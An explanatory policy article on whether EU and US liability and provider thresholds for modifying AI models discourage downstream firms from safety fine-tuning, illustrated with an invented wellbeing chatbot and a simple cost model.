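# Do liability thresholds discourage downstream firms from adding their own safety fine-tuning?

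## Building on another company's model, and the question at issue

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and often images, to do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing code and holding a conversation. Training one from scratch costs more than most companies can afford, so a company that wants to sell an AI product usually builds on a model that another company has trained. That model is the base model, the company that trained it is the base-model developer, and the company that builds the product is the integrator.

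Some laws treat an integrator that changes the base model heavily enough as though it had made the model itself, with the duties and legal exposure that follow. The threshold is the amount or kind of change at which this happens. Lawmakers have reason to set one, since an integrator can make a model less safe as easily as it can make it safer. But safety fine-tuning also changes the model, so a firm that fears crossing the threshold may prefer to leave the model alone and add written instructions and a filter instead.

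### From training run to product

The base-model developer does the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, using data from outside suppliers and computing power that it owns or rents. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, place Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in this group. Other companies then get access to the model in one of two ways. Some developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open model. Other developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers while customers send text in and receive text back. Customers can train a closed model further only through a service the developer offers. The customer cleans its data, uploads it and pays a fee that usually depends on the volume, and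 the developer runs the training on its own machines (*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, 2026).

The integrator comes next. It adapts the model, or simply connects it to an interface, and sells the result. It may sell directly to the public, through an app store, or to another business such as an employer or a clinic. One company can have several of these roles at once. For example, OpenAI trains models, sells its own chatbot and runs a store for versions that other people have customised.

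A small number of suppliers make the models that a very large number of developers build on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) names seven suppliers whose models underlie most AI agents. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, held over 900,000 of them when Williams and colleagues wrote, many apparently modified versions of existing ones. By September 2026, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted just over three million. There are so many largely because modifying a model is cheap. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

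### What an integrator can change

Suppose a small firm sells a wellbeing chatbot to adults who want to talk through stress, poor sleep or loneliness. The chatbot runs on an open model the firm downloaded, which has 70 billion parameters (weights). Someone in danger will eventually write to it, so before launch the firm has to decide whether to train the model to recognise signs of crisis or make do with a prompt and a filter.

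The shallowest way for a downstream firm to adapt a model is to write a system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation. The firm might use it to instruct the model never to offer a diagnosis and to give a crisis line's number whenever a user mentions self-harm. Retrieval goes a little further. A search program looks through documents the firm has chosen, such as an up-to-date list of helplines by country, and pastes the relevant passage into the model's input. A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks the user's message or the model's reply. It can block or replace a reply, or add something to the screen. Anthropic runs one on its Claude.ai chatbot that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines.

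None of this changes the base model's weights, and any filter the firm trains is a separate model. A product that uses only these methods is a wrapper.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The firm supplies an example conversation, and the training software measures how likely the model was to produce the reply the firm wanted, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely. It repeats this over thousands of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this takes roughly a terabyte of fast memory, compared with about 140 gigabytes just to hold the model.

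A small firm would more likely train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each original weight matrix W stays frozen. Training sets two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. With B at 8,192 by 16 and A at 16 by 8,192, training sets only about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter can be stored in its own file, which leaves the downloaded weights unchanged on disk. But the model that answers users still runs on altered numbers, so Hacker and Holweg list adapters as a form of fine-tuning in *The regulation of fine-tuning*.

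In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring program rates them, and training shifts the weights towards the replies that scored well. The scoring program is usually trained on people's rankings of pairs of replies, hence the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An integrator that does any of these three kinds of training, including with adapters, is a modifier.

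### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse, warn or respond more safely, rather than to give it a new skill. Both kinds of training use the same methods and differ only in their examples. The wellbeing firm, for instance, could train its model to lead users through a relaxation exercise, then use the same process to train it to notice when a user is in danger. A legal test based on the amount of computing power used, or on whether the weights have changed, will not distinguish safety fine-tuning from training that adds a skill.

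One example in the firm's training data might be a conversation in which a user has talked for half an hour about bad sleep and a recent divorce, and has mentioned in passing that a neighbour is going to take the dog. The user then writes that they feel calm for the first time in months and that everything will be simpler after Sunday. No message mentions suicide. The example pairs this conversation with the reply a clinician would want, which responds to what the user has said, asks plainly whether they are thinking of ending their life, gives a crisis line's number and stays on the subject. For reinforcement learning, the firm would add a worse reply, perhaps one that says it is good the user feels calm and suggests a breathing exercise, and record which of the two the clinician preferred. The firm would also need conversations that look alarming but are harmless, such as a nursing student's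 questions about suicide prevention, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Without those, the model may learn to give a crisis line's number in response to every sad remark.

The large developers do this kind of work on their own models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach its model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI later added training on warning signs that emerge only over the course of a conversation, as in the invented example above. Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning and tests them on benign, ambiguous and clearly dangerous messages. It also uses a system prompt and the filter already mentioned. The wellbeing firm would likewise be adding training to a prompt and a filter, and the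 open question is whether it makes that extra effort.

Training can also do harm. In one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a chatbot sometimes gives suicidal advice because its makers left psychological warning signs out of the RLHF data. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. A firm trying to make its chatbot safer could therefore make it less safe, and this is the best reason to hold modifiers accountable.

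### Duties to a regulator and liability to the injured

"Liability threshold" is a loose phrase, because it covers two kinds of legal burden that arise at different times and benefit different people.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, which it defines as parties that develop an AI model or system, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model providers that neglect them.

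Civil liability means having to compensate people for harm. Someone who was harmed brings a claim, and a court decides it under product liability or negligence law. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to expressly cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. National negligence law covers other harms and can also apply to these.

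Suppose the chatbot answers the user in the example with a breathing exercise and the user dies. The family can bring a civil liability claim against the firm even if the firm never changed the model's weights, because anyone who offers a product like this to the public must take reasonable care. If the Commission instead asks how the firm documented its training, it is enforcing provider duties, which it can do even when nobody has been hurt.

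The AI Act also distinguishes between a model and the system around it. The firm normally becomes the provider of an AI system by selling a chatbot under its own name, whichever plan it chooses. Whether it also becomes the provider of a model depends on training. The boundary between model and system is not always clear, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that gaps in the definitions create uncertainty about who owes which duties.

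A firm may also take on both burdens at once. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm which becomes a new provider by modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, and they expect courts to consult the Act when deciding what reasonable care requires. If courts agree, which they may not, a firm that crosses one threshold will generally have crossed the other too.

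### The argument in four steps

The claim that thresholds discourage safety training is really four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Safety fine-tuning can cross the threshold, or can seem to.
2. Crossing it is costly.
3. Firms respond by not training.
4. The product they sell instead is less safe.

The first claim depends heavily on the words "seem to". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become model providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original training compute. A small firm could easily get a different impression from other sources. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on building compliance into software, warns that a deployer (a business user of an AI system) that fine-tunes another company's model can be reclassified as a provider. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning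 on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed what a model could do, and it urges firms to consider carefully whether they have made a new model. Hacker and Holweg would treat RLHF as a substantial modification in most cases, regardless of the compute used.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and can add up to 17% to development costs. These are upper figures, and they do not describe a firm that has trained one adapter. Under the Act's preamble, a modifier's duties should extend only to the modification. Still, a much smaller cost, or even the legal fees for finding out what its duties are, may deter a small company from spending a few weeks on crisis training.

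Evidence is scarcest for the third claim, which is about behaviour. Yew and colleagues offer a nearly identical hypothesis, that a deployer of a high-risk system might steer it with prompts and avoid fine-tuning so that it can argue it has made no substantial modification. They acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of firms working around the Act. No study appears to have measured whether AI firms give up safety training for this reason. The nearest is by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, who searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face and found 1,394 with a relevant mention of the AI Act, about 0.03%. This suggests that few publishers have the Act much in mind, at least when they write these pages. But the search could not detect firms that decided against training a model, because they would have no page for it.

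The fourth claim depends on how well a prompt and a filter can replace training. For the wellbeing chatbot, it depends on whether they would detect the user who is giving away the dog.

People who accept all four steps conclude that the rules deter safety work, since a firm can avoid both the cost and the uncertainty by not changing the weights. Others reject the first step because they think modifiers meet the thresholds too rarely for the rules to affect anyone's decision about safety training. Still others think legal responsibility makes modifiers more careful, so those who do train a model test it properly and sell a safer product.

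## Where the law draws the line between using a model and being its provider

Whether training on crisis conversations would make the wellbeing firm a provider or manufacturer depends on which law applies. The EU has separate thresholds for general-purpose models, AI systems in sensitive uses, and product liability. In the United States, the existing state laws mostly concern a few very large developers.

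### General-purpose models: the one-third test

The AI Act does not specify how much an integrator must change a general-purpose model to become the provider of a new one. Its preamble mentions only that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks the model can do. Systemic risk is the large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that the most advanced models might cause.

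A firm cannot easily tell whether a change is significant, so the guidelines add an indicative criterion, the one-third test. A modifier counts as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model noticeably and to involve enough new data to matter for copyright.

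A modifier may not know how much compute the base-model developer used. If it cannot estimate the amount either, a fixed number replaces it:

- For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk.
- For any other base model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 as its indicative minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

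The lower fallback can be much stricter than the test it replaces. If a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of that is 2 × 10^24, about sixty times the fallback. But a firm that knows how many parameters the model has and how much text it was trained on can usually estimate its training compute, and the guidelines accept a 30% margin of error.

For a base model without systemic risk, only the compute used directly to update the weights counts toward the threshold. The count is broader for models with systemic risk, but a firm can still leave out evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and the training of the scoring program used in reinforcement learning. A firm can therefore test its model as thoroughly as it likes without getting closer to the threshold.

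Further training typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so the wellbeing firm's crisis training would fall far below the one-third threshold. The firm would remain the provider of an AI system, the chatbot, without becoming the provider of a model. As a system provider, it has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it would also have to do that if it only put a wrapper around the model.

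The one-third test is only a rule of thumb, so some doubt remains. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to these rules, calls significant change the "core materiality test". A small training run that greatly altered a model's capabilities could in principle meet it. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. But only the Commission enforces the duties of model providers, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A firm that trains one adapter therefore faces little risk of enforcement, because its training falls far below the published threshold.

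Branding may also matter. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick, also a law firm, reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible for smaller modifications, even ones it did not make, unless the modifier places the modified model on the market under its own name. The wellbeing firm puts its name on a chatbot rather than a model, but the Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company offers it inside a web chatbot. Orrick's exception is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, but it could still worry a cautious lawyer.

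It can even be unclear which company modified the model. If the firm trained a closed model through the base-model developer's service, the developer would still hold the weights. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding this.

These rules apply whether or not the training makes the model safer. Even a large fall in systemic risk counts as a significant change in that risk. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category, although the provider can use them to meet its duty to reduce the risk.

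### What a modifier owes after crossing the one-third threshold

Under *Recital 109* of the Act, a firm that crosses the threshold by modifying a model has a provider's duties only for the modification. It would have to document what it changed, describe the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If it had no office in the EU, it would also need an authorised representative there. Under the same recital, small companies should have simpler ways to comply, so that the cost is not excessive and does not discourage them from using such models.

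The burden is much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The modifier then takes on the extra duties that apply to the most capable models, and must also notify the Commission and protect the model against theft. A company modifying one of these models therefore has more reason to stay below the one-third threshold than one modifying a small open model.

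The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a small firm could therefore, in theory, be fined €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

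The guidelines do not appear to have changed since they came out. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and experience require, but as late as May 2026 its publication page showed only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in a July update, gives the publication date as 18 July 2026. This is probably a slip, since the day and month match, though it could refer to a revision.

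### High-risk systems: substantial modification

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. They also include AI in products such as medical devices, if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess those products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

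A chatbot for people who want to talk about stress or poor sleep is not on the list, but two choices by the firm could change that. If it advertised the chatbot as a treatment for depression, the product could become a medical device and need outside assessment. If it added a voice mode that detected despair in how a user sounds, it could be running an emotion recognition system. Article 3(39) defines such a system as one that infers emotions from biometric data, which can include a voice but ordinarily not typed words.

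Suppose the firm does sell the chatbot as a treatment, and the chatbot is high-risk. The threshold is then a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change to an AI system that

- happens after the system goes on the market or into service,
- was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and
- either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

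Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the company already using it will keep using it. Under Article 25(1), a company other than the original provider becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

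The definition applies only after a system has reached the market, so crisis training before launch is part of developing the chatbot, and the initial assessment covers it. But six months after launch, the firm might discover that its chatbot misses users who are giving away their belongings, and train it on new examples. Better detection changes the system's accuracy, which is one of the high-risk requirements. If the firm had not planned for this change, it might need a new assessment before it could release the safer version.

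It can avoid that by planning ahead. The initial assessment could describe regular retraining on crisis conversations and limit how far the chatbot's behaviour may move. For systems that continue to learn while in use, Article 43(4) protects changes that the provider determined in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that estimates surgical risk. Under a plan declared beforehand, its provider recalibrates it on a larger group of patients and makes it more accurate for the elderly. Schnurr thinks this would probably not be a substantial modification. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

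A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt, and it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. Schnurr also suggests that official guidance should cover revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and replacement guardrails as well as fine-tuning, since all of them can alter a system's risks. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer that steers a high-risk system with prompts might argue that it has made no substantial modification. If the Commission agrees with Schnurr, the deployer will not be able to assume this.

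### When the high-risk rules start, and the missing guidelines

These rules do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including the chatbot sold as a treatment. The Annex III rules were previously due in August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

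The Omnibus also helps a company that takes over as provider. The original provider already had to cooperate with that company, and the amended Article 25 now specifies that cooperation includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

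A separate provision gives firms a reason not to redesign older systems. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarified which systems benefit from this grace period. A firm could lose the exemption by redesigning an older system, even if the redesign made it safer. The Act does not define a significant design change, so it is uncertain whether crisis training would count as one.

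The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but does not seem to have published them. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, more than three months after the original date. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on obligations will come later. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and Mayer Brown's list of new AI Act guidance at the end of July does not include them. Firms have more than a year before the high-risk rules apply, but those already designing products have to guess where the threshold will be.

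### Any change, or only a change for the worse

Under Article 3(23), a change counts if the system's compliance "is affected", and the text does not require the effect to be bad. Schnurr calls the definition direction-neutral, mainly because a modification might take a system out of the high-risk category altogether. The same wording can cover crisis training that makes a chatbot more accurate. The one-third test is also direction-neutral, since both tests count any large change, whether it raises or lowers risk.

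Other EU product rules work differently. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product law, has three criteria for treating a modified product as new. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, it must change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Third, someone must then supply the modified product or put it into service.

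The General Product Safety Regulation, which has covered most consumer products since 13 December 2024, has a similar test in Article 13. A physical or digital modification is substantial if it affects safety, the initial risk assessment did not foresee it, and it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. Anyone else who makes a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall safety. This is mostly a test of increased risk, although a modification that changes the nature of a hazard could meet it without making the product more dangerous.

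The laws probably differ because they are meant to protect different things. A conformity assessment covers a particular system, with its data, documents and test results. Once the system changes in a way that affects those results, the assessment no longer describes what is on sale, and nobody knows whether the change was an improvement until someone tests it. Most ordinary consumer goods never go through an outside assessment. The law on these goods has to separate repairs and refurbishment, which there is no reason to burden, from alterations that make a product dangerous.

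The contrast may turn out smaller than the wording suggests. Recital 128 of the AI Act ties its definition to the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law, which is the Blue Guide's. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same words as the AI Act. Yet according to Schnurr, the Commission's draft guidance on that law distinguishes substantial software updates from routine ones by whether they introduce new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, crisis training that clearly improves a high-risk chatbot would usually fall below the threshold.

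A risk-increase test would not clear every attempt at safety training either. The wellbeing firm might train its model to ask directly about suicide, and the model might then ask people who are merely tired. Or the model might give out a crisis line's number so readily that users stop confiding in the chatbot. Either effect could be a new hazard, even if the chatbot had become safer overall. The firm would have to test for such effects to know whether it had crossed the threshold.

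### Product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The one-third compute test does not apply to product liability, because the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law. A firm could be far below the compute threshold and still count as the manufacturer of a defective product.

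Under Article 4(18) of the directive, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in EU or national product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk.

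Whether a change raises or lowers risk can therefore matter for one chatbot and not for another. For the ordinary wellbeing chatbot, a court would apply either the General Product Safety Regulation or the directive's own definition, and both depend on whether the change increases risk. For a high-risk chatbot, the relevant safety rule may be Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which doesn't distinguish between changes that raise risk and changes that lower it. That wording would then carry over into civil liability, and an unplanned improvement could count as a substantial modification. No court has yet decided this.

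Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The wellbeing firm is already the chatbot's manufacturer, whether or not it does any training, because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name.

Article 8(2) would matter more to one of the firm's customers. Suppose a chain of clinics buys the finished chatbot, trains it further on conversations with its own patients and offers it to them. If the training creates a new hazard, the chain becomes a manufacturer. Article 11(1)(g) then gives it a defence if it can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. Someone who replaces a bicycle's battery could use this defence if the defect is in the brakes. This is harder to prove after fine-tuning, because an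 adapter can influence every reply the model gives. The effects of a wrapper, such as a separate filter, are easier to isolate, so the defence favours wrappers over training.

Article 11(2), by contrast, gives firms a reason to add safety training. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, including a software update, a substantial modification or a failure to supply updates "necessary to maintain safety". A firm may therefore be liable if it learns that its chatbot misses certain warning signs and could fix this by training, but does not.

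Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period when the modified version becomes available. Under the directive's preamble, a substantial software update counts as a new release on the day it happens. A chatbot launched before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new directive if it is substantially updated after that date.

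### The United States

No federal law in the United States sets a general threshold for those who modify AI models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so the wellbeing firm would not become one by training an adapter, even on a frontier model.

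Companies that do qualify as frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase or exempt safety improvements. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For OpenAI or Anthropic, another report adds little to the work they already do.

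Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, with the same focus on large developers and the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Like California's law, it does not cover a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

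Colorado came closest to setting a threshold that ordinary modifiers would meet. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that intentionally and substantially modified an AI system would have become a developer with its own legal duties. A deliberate change would have counted only if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an automated system. Training that reduced bias without creating such a risk would have been exempt. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The wellbeing chatbot makes no such decisions, so neither version would cover it.

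The federal AI LEAD Act would reach much further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025 to let people harmed by AI products sue under federal product liability law. A deployer that substantially modified a product would be liable as a developer if the modification caused the harm. The bill sets no compute threshold, so even a small training run could count as a substantial modification. The causation requirement would give some protection to a firm whose safety training worked, since the family of someone who died would have to link the death to that training. A firm whose training prevented many deaths but contributed to one would have less protection.

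An earlier California bill, SB 1047, took an approach much like the EU's. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a very large model as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the 10^26 operations that defined a very large model, close to the Commission's one-third. Otherwise, the modified version would have remained the original developer's responsibility. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

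In most of the country, someone harmed by the wellbeing chatbot would therefore rely on state negligence and product liability law, which has no numerical threshold. The table lists the thresholds in the statutes, guidelines and bills.

| Law and status | What counts | Does it matter whether the change raises or lowers risk? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk; as a guide, over a third of the original training compute | No | Provider duties for the modification only, with heavier duties if the base model has systemic risk |
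| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Not on the wording; guidelines pending | New conformity assessment; another company that makes the change becomes the provider |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation; since 13 December 2024 (the non-binding Blue Guide is similar) | Unforeseen change that affects safety and alters the hazard, creates a new one or raises the risk | Yes, mostly | Manufacturer's duties for the changed part or the whole product |
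| EU Product Liability Directive; products released after 9 December 2026 | Whatever product safety law treats as substantial; otherwise an unforeseen change that also alters the hazard or raises the risk | Usually; perhaps not for high-risk AI | Liability as a manufacturer, with a defence for unaffected parts |
| California SB 53; since 1 January 2026 | Training a model with over 10^26 operations; for developers already covered, releasing a substantially modified version | No | Transparency report; further duties for large developers |
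| New York RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's SB 53 | No | Safety and reporting duties for large developers |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024; replaced before taking effect | Deliberate change that creates a new, foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Developer's duties |
| Federal AI LEAD Act; bill only | Substantial modification that causes harm | Only through the need to prove causation | Liability as a developer |
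| California SB 1047; vetoed in September 2024 | Fine-tuning a very large model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million | No | Full duties as the developer of a new model |

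## The case that thresholds discourage safety training

A threshold can discourage safety training even in a firm that cares about safety, if the firm expects that becoming a provider will cost money and that leaving the model alone will avoid this. Hacker and Holweg assume that firms will behave this way, although they would extend provider duties to more modifiers than the European Commission does. Providers carry most of the AI Act's duties and deployers carry few, so in their view firms "will – and should" arrange their roles and contracts to limit the risk of becoming providers. They also advise companies that do not specialise in large models to avoid falling under Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

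Firms can avoid counting as a model's provider in some ways that do no harm. Hacker and Holweg think a company that puts its own name on someone else's model should count as the provider, and they suggest using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" instead. But if the wellbeing firm avoids provider status by not training its chatbot on crisis conversations, its users may be less safe.

Williams and colleagues warn that a firm facing a compute threshold could make a model more dangerous and still escape the rules, by stopping its fine-tuning just below the threshold or designing its training to use less compute. A careful firm has the same incentive to stay below the threshold, and it may cut safety training first, because that uses compute it could spend on a skill customers will pay for. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidelines leave open whether successive modifications count together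 toward the threshold, and advises firms to keep track of them. If they do count together, each round of safety training brings the firm closer to the threshold.

Few firms train on that scale. Many more might worry about a test of whether a change is "substantial", and for them a wrapper looks like the cautious choice. Yew and colleagues raise the same possibility and note that a prompt could keep this advantage even when fine-tuning would have the same effect. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, argues that AI regulation should not favour one technical design over another without a clear justification, such as accountability. If fine-tuning carries a legal risk that prompting does not, the law favours wrappers even where training would protect users better.

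### The firm's calculation

A simple model shows how this could change a firm's decision. The firm trains if

(p·s − p′·s′)·H > c + π·K

The left side is the reduction in the damages the firm expects to pay. The right side is what it expects training to cost.

- p and p′ are the chances of serious harm without and with training.
- s and s′ are the shares of the damages that the firm ends up bearing, without and with training.
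- H is the total damages if the harm happens.
- c is the cost of the training itself.
- π is the firm's own estimate of the chance that training will make it a provider.
- K is the extra cost of a provider's duties.

In a hypothetical case, a death would lead to €5 million in damages, and crisis training would cost €50,000 and cut the chance of a death from 10% to 4%. The firm bears half the damages whether or not it trains the model, because an insurer or the base-model developer pays the rest. It therefore expects to pay €250,000 in damages without training (10% × 0.5 × €5 million) and €100,000 with it. The €150,000 saving exceeds the cost of training, so the firm trains.

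Now suppose the firm sees a 30% chance that training will make it a provider, which would cost €400,000, the upper estimate of compliance costs that Yew and colleagues cite. The expected compliance cost is €120,000, which brings the total to €170,000. This is more than the €150,000 the firm would save, so it does not train.

That decision leaves society €130,000 worse off, because training would have prevented €300,000 of expected harm at a total cost of €170,000. The firm decides against it because other people pay half the damages, so training would save the firm only €150,000. If it had to pay all the damages, it would save the full €300,000 and go ahead despite the duties.

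Training the model could also raise the firm's share of the damages, because the base-model developer can then blame the training for a bad reply that the firm could otherwise have blamed on the base model. If the firm's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it expects to pay €180,000 after training instead of €100,000. Its gain falls to €70,000, which is only €20,000 more than the training costs.

| Invented case | Firm's gain | Firm's expected cost | Does it train? |
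|---|---|---|---|
| No provider duties; share stays at 0.5 | €150,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
| 30% chance of €400,000 in duties; share stays at 0.5 | €150,000 | €170,000 | No |
| No provider duties; share rises to 0.9 | €70,000 | €50,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| 6% chance of €400,000 in duties; share rises to 0.9 | €70,000 | €74,000 | No |

The firm would train in the second case if it put the chance of becoming a provider below 25%, but in the fourth case only if it put that chance below 5%. Together, two fairly small legal worries can therefore deter a firm from training even when neither would alone.

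The firm's share of the damages might not rise that far. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the base model and the modified one. They would hold the modifier liable if only the modified model gives the harmful reply, the base model's developer liable if both models give it, and possibly both companies liable if the training made the problem worse. Most failures that remain after crisis training would probably already exist in the base model, so its developer would still owe part of the damages. But the firm's share could rise if it could not prove where the fault lay, or if its contract made it responsible for everything a modified model does. Tort law's treatment of people who volunteer to make something safer could also matter.

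A minimum safety standard would have a different effect from a liability threshold. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses such a standard in a game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it, where one or both must reach a set level of safety. A specialist that falls short of the minimum can train its model until it complies, whereas under a threshold the same training makes it liable.

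### Why small changes can look risky

The firm acts on its own estimate of π, which can be high even if the true chance is tiny. Williams and colleagues note that firms are less certain whether the rules cover them when the criteria are general rather than numerical. An example of a general criterion is whether a modifier has reason to believe it raised the risk to an unacceptable level. The AI Act's test for high-risk systems is also general, and even the one-third test is only a guide.

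A year before the guidelines were published, the law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) that it expected regulators to decide case by case whether fine-tuning had produced a new model. It suggested that one criterion could be the technical and organisational effort involved. That criterion would count against a careful firm, because hiring clinicians to write and compare replies takes far more effort than training a chatbot on messages copied from a forum.

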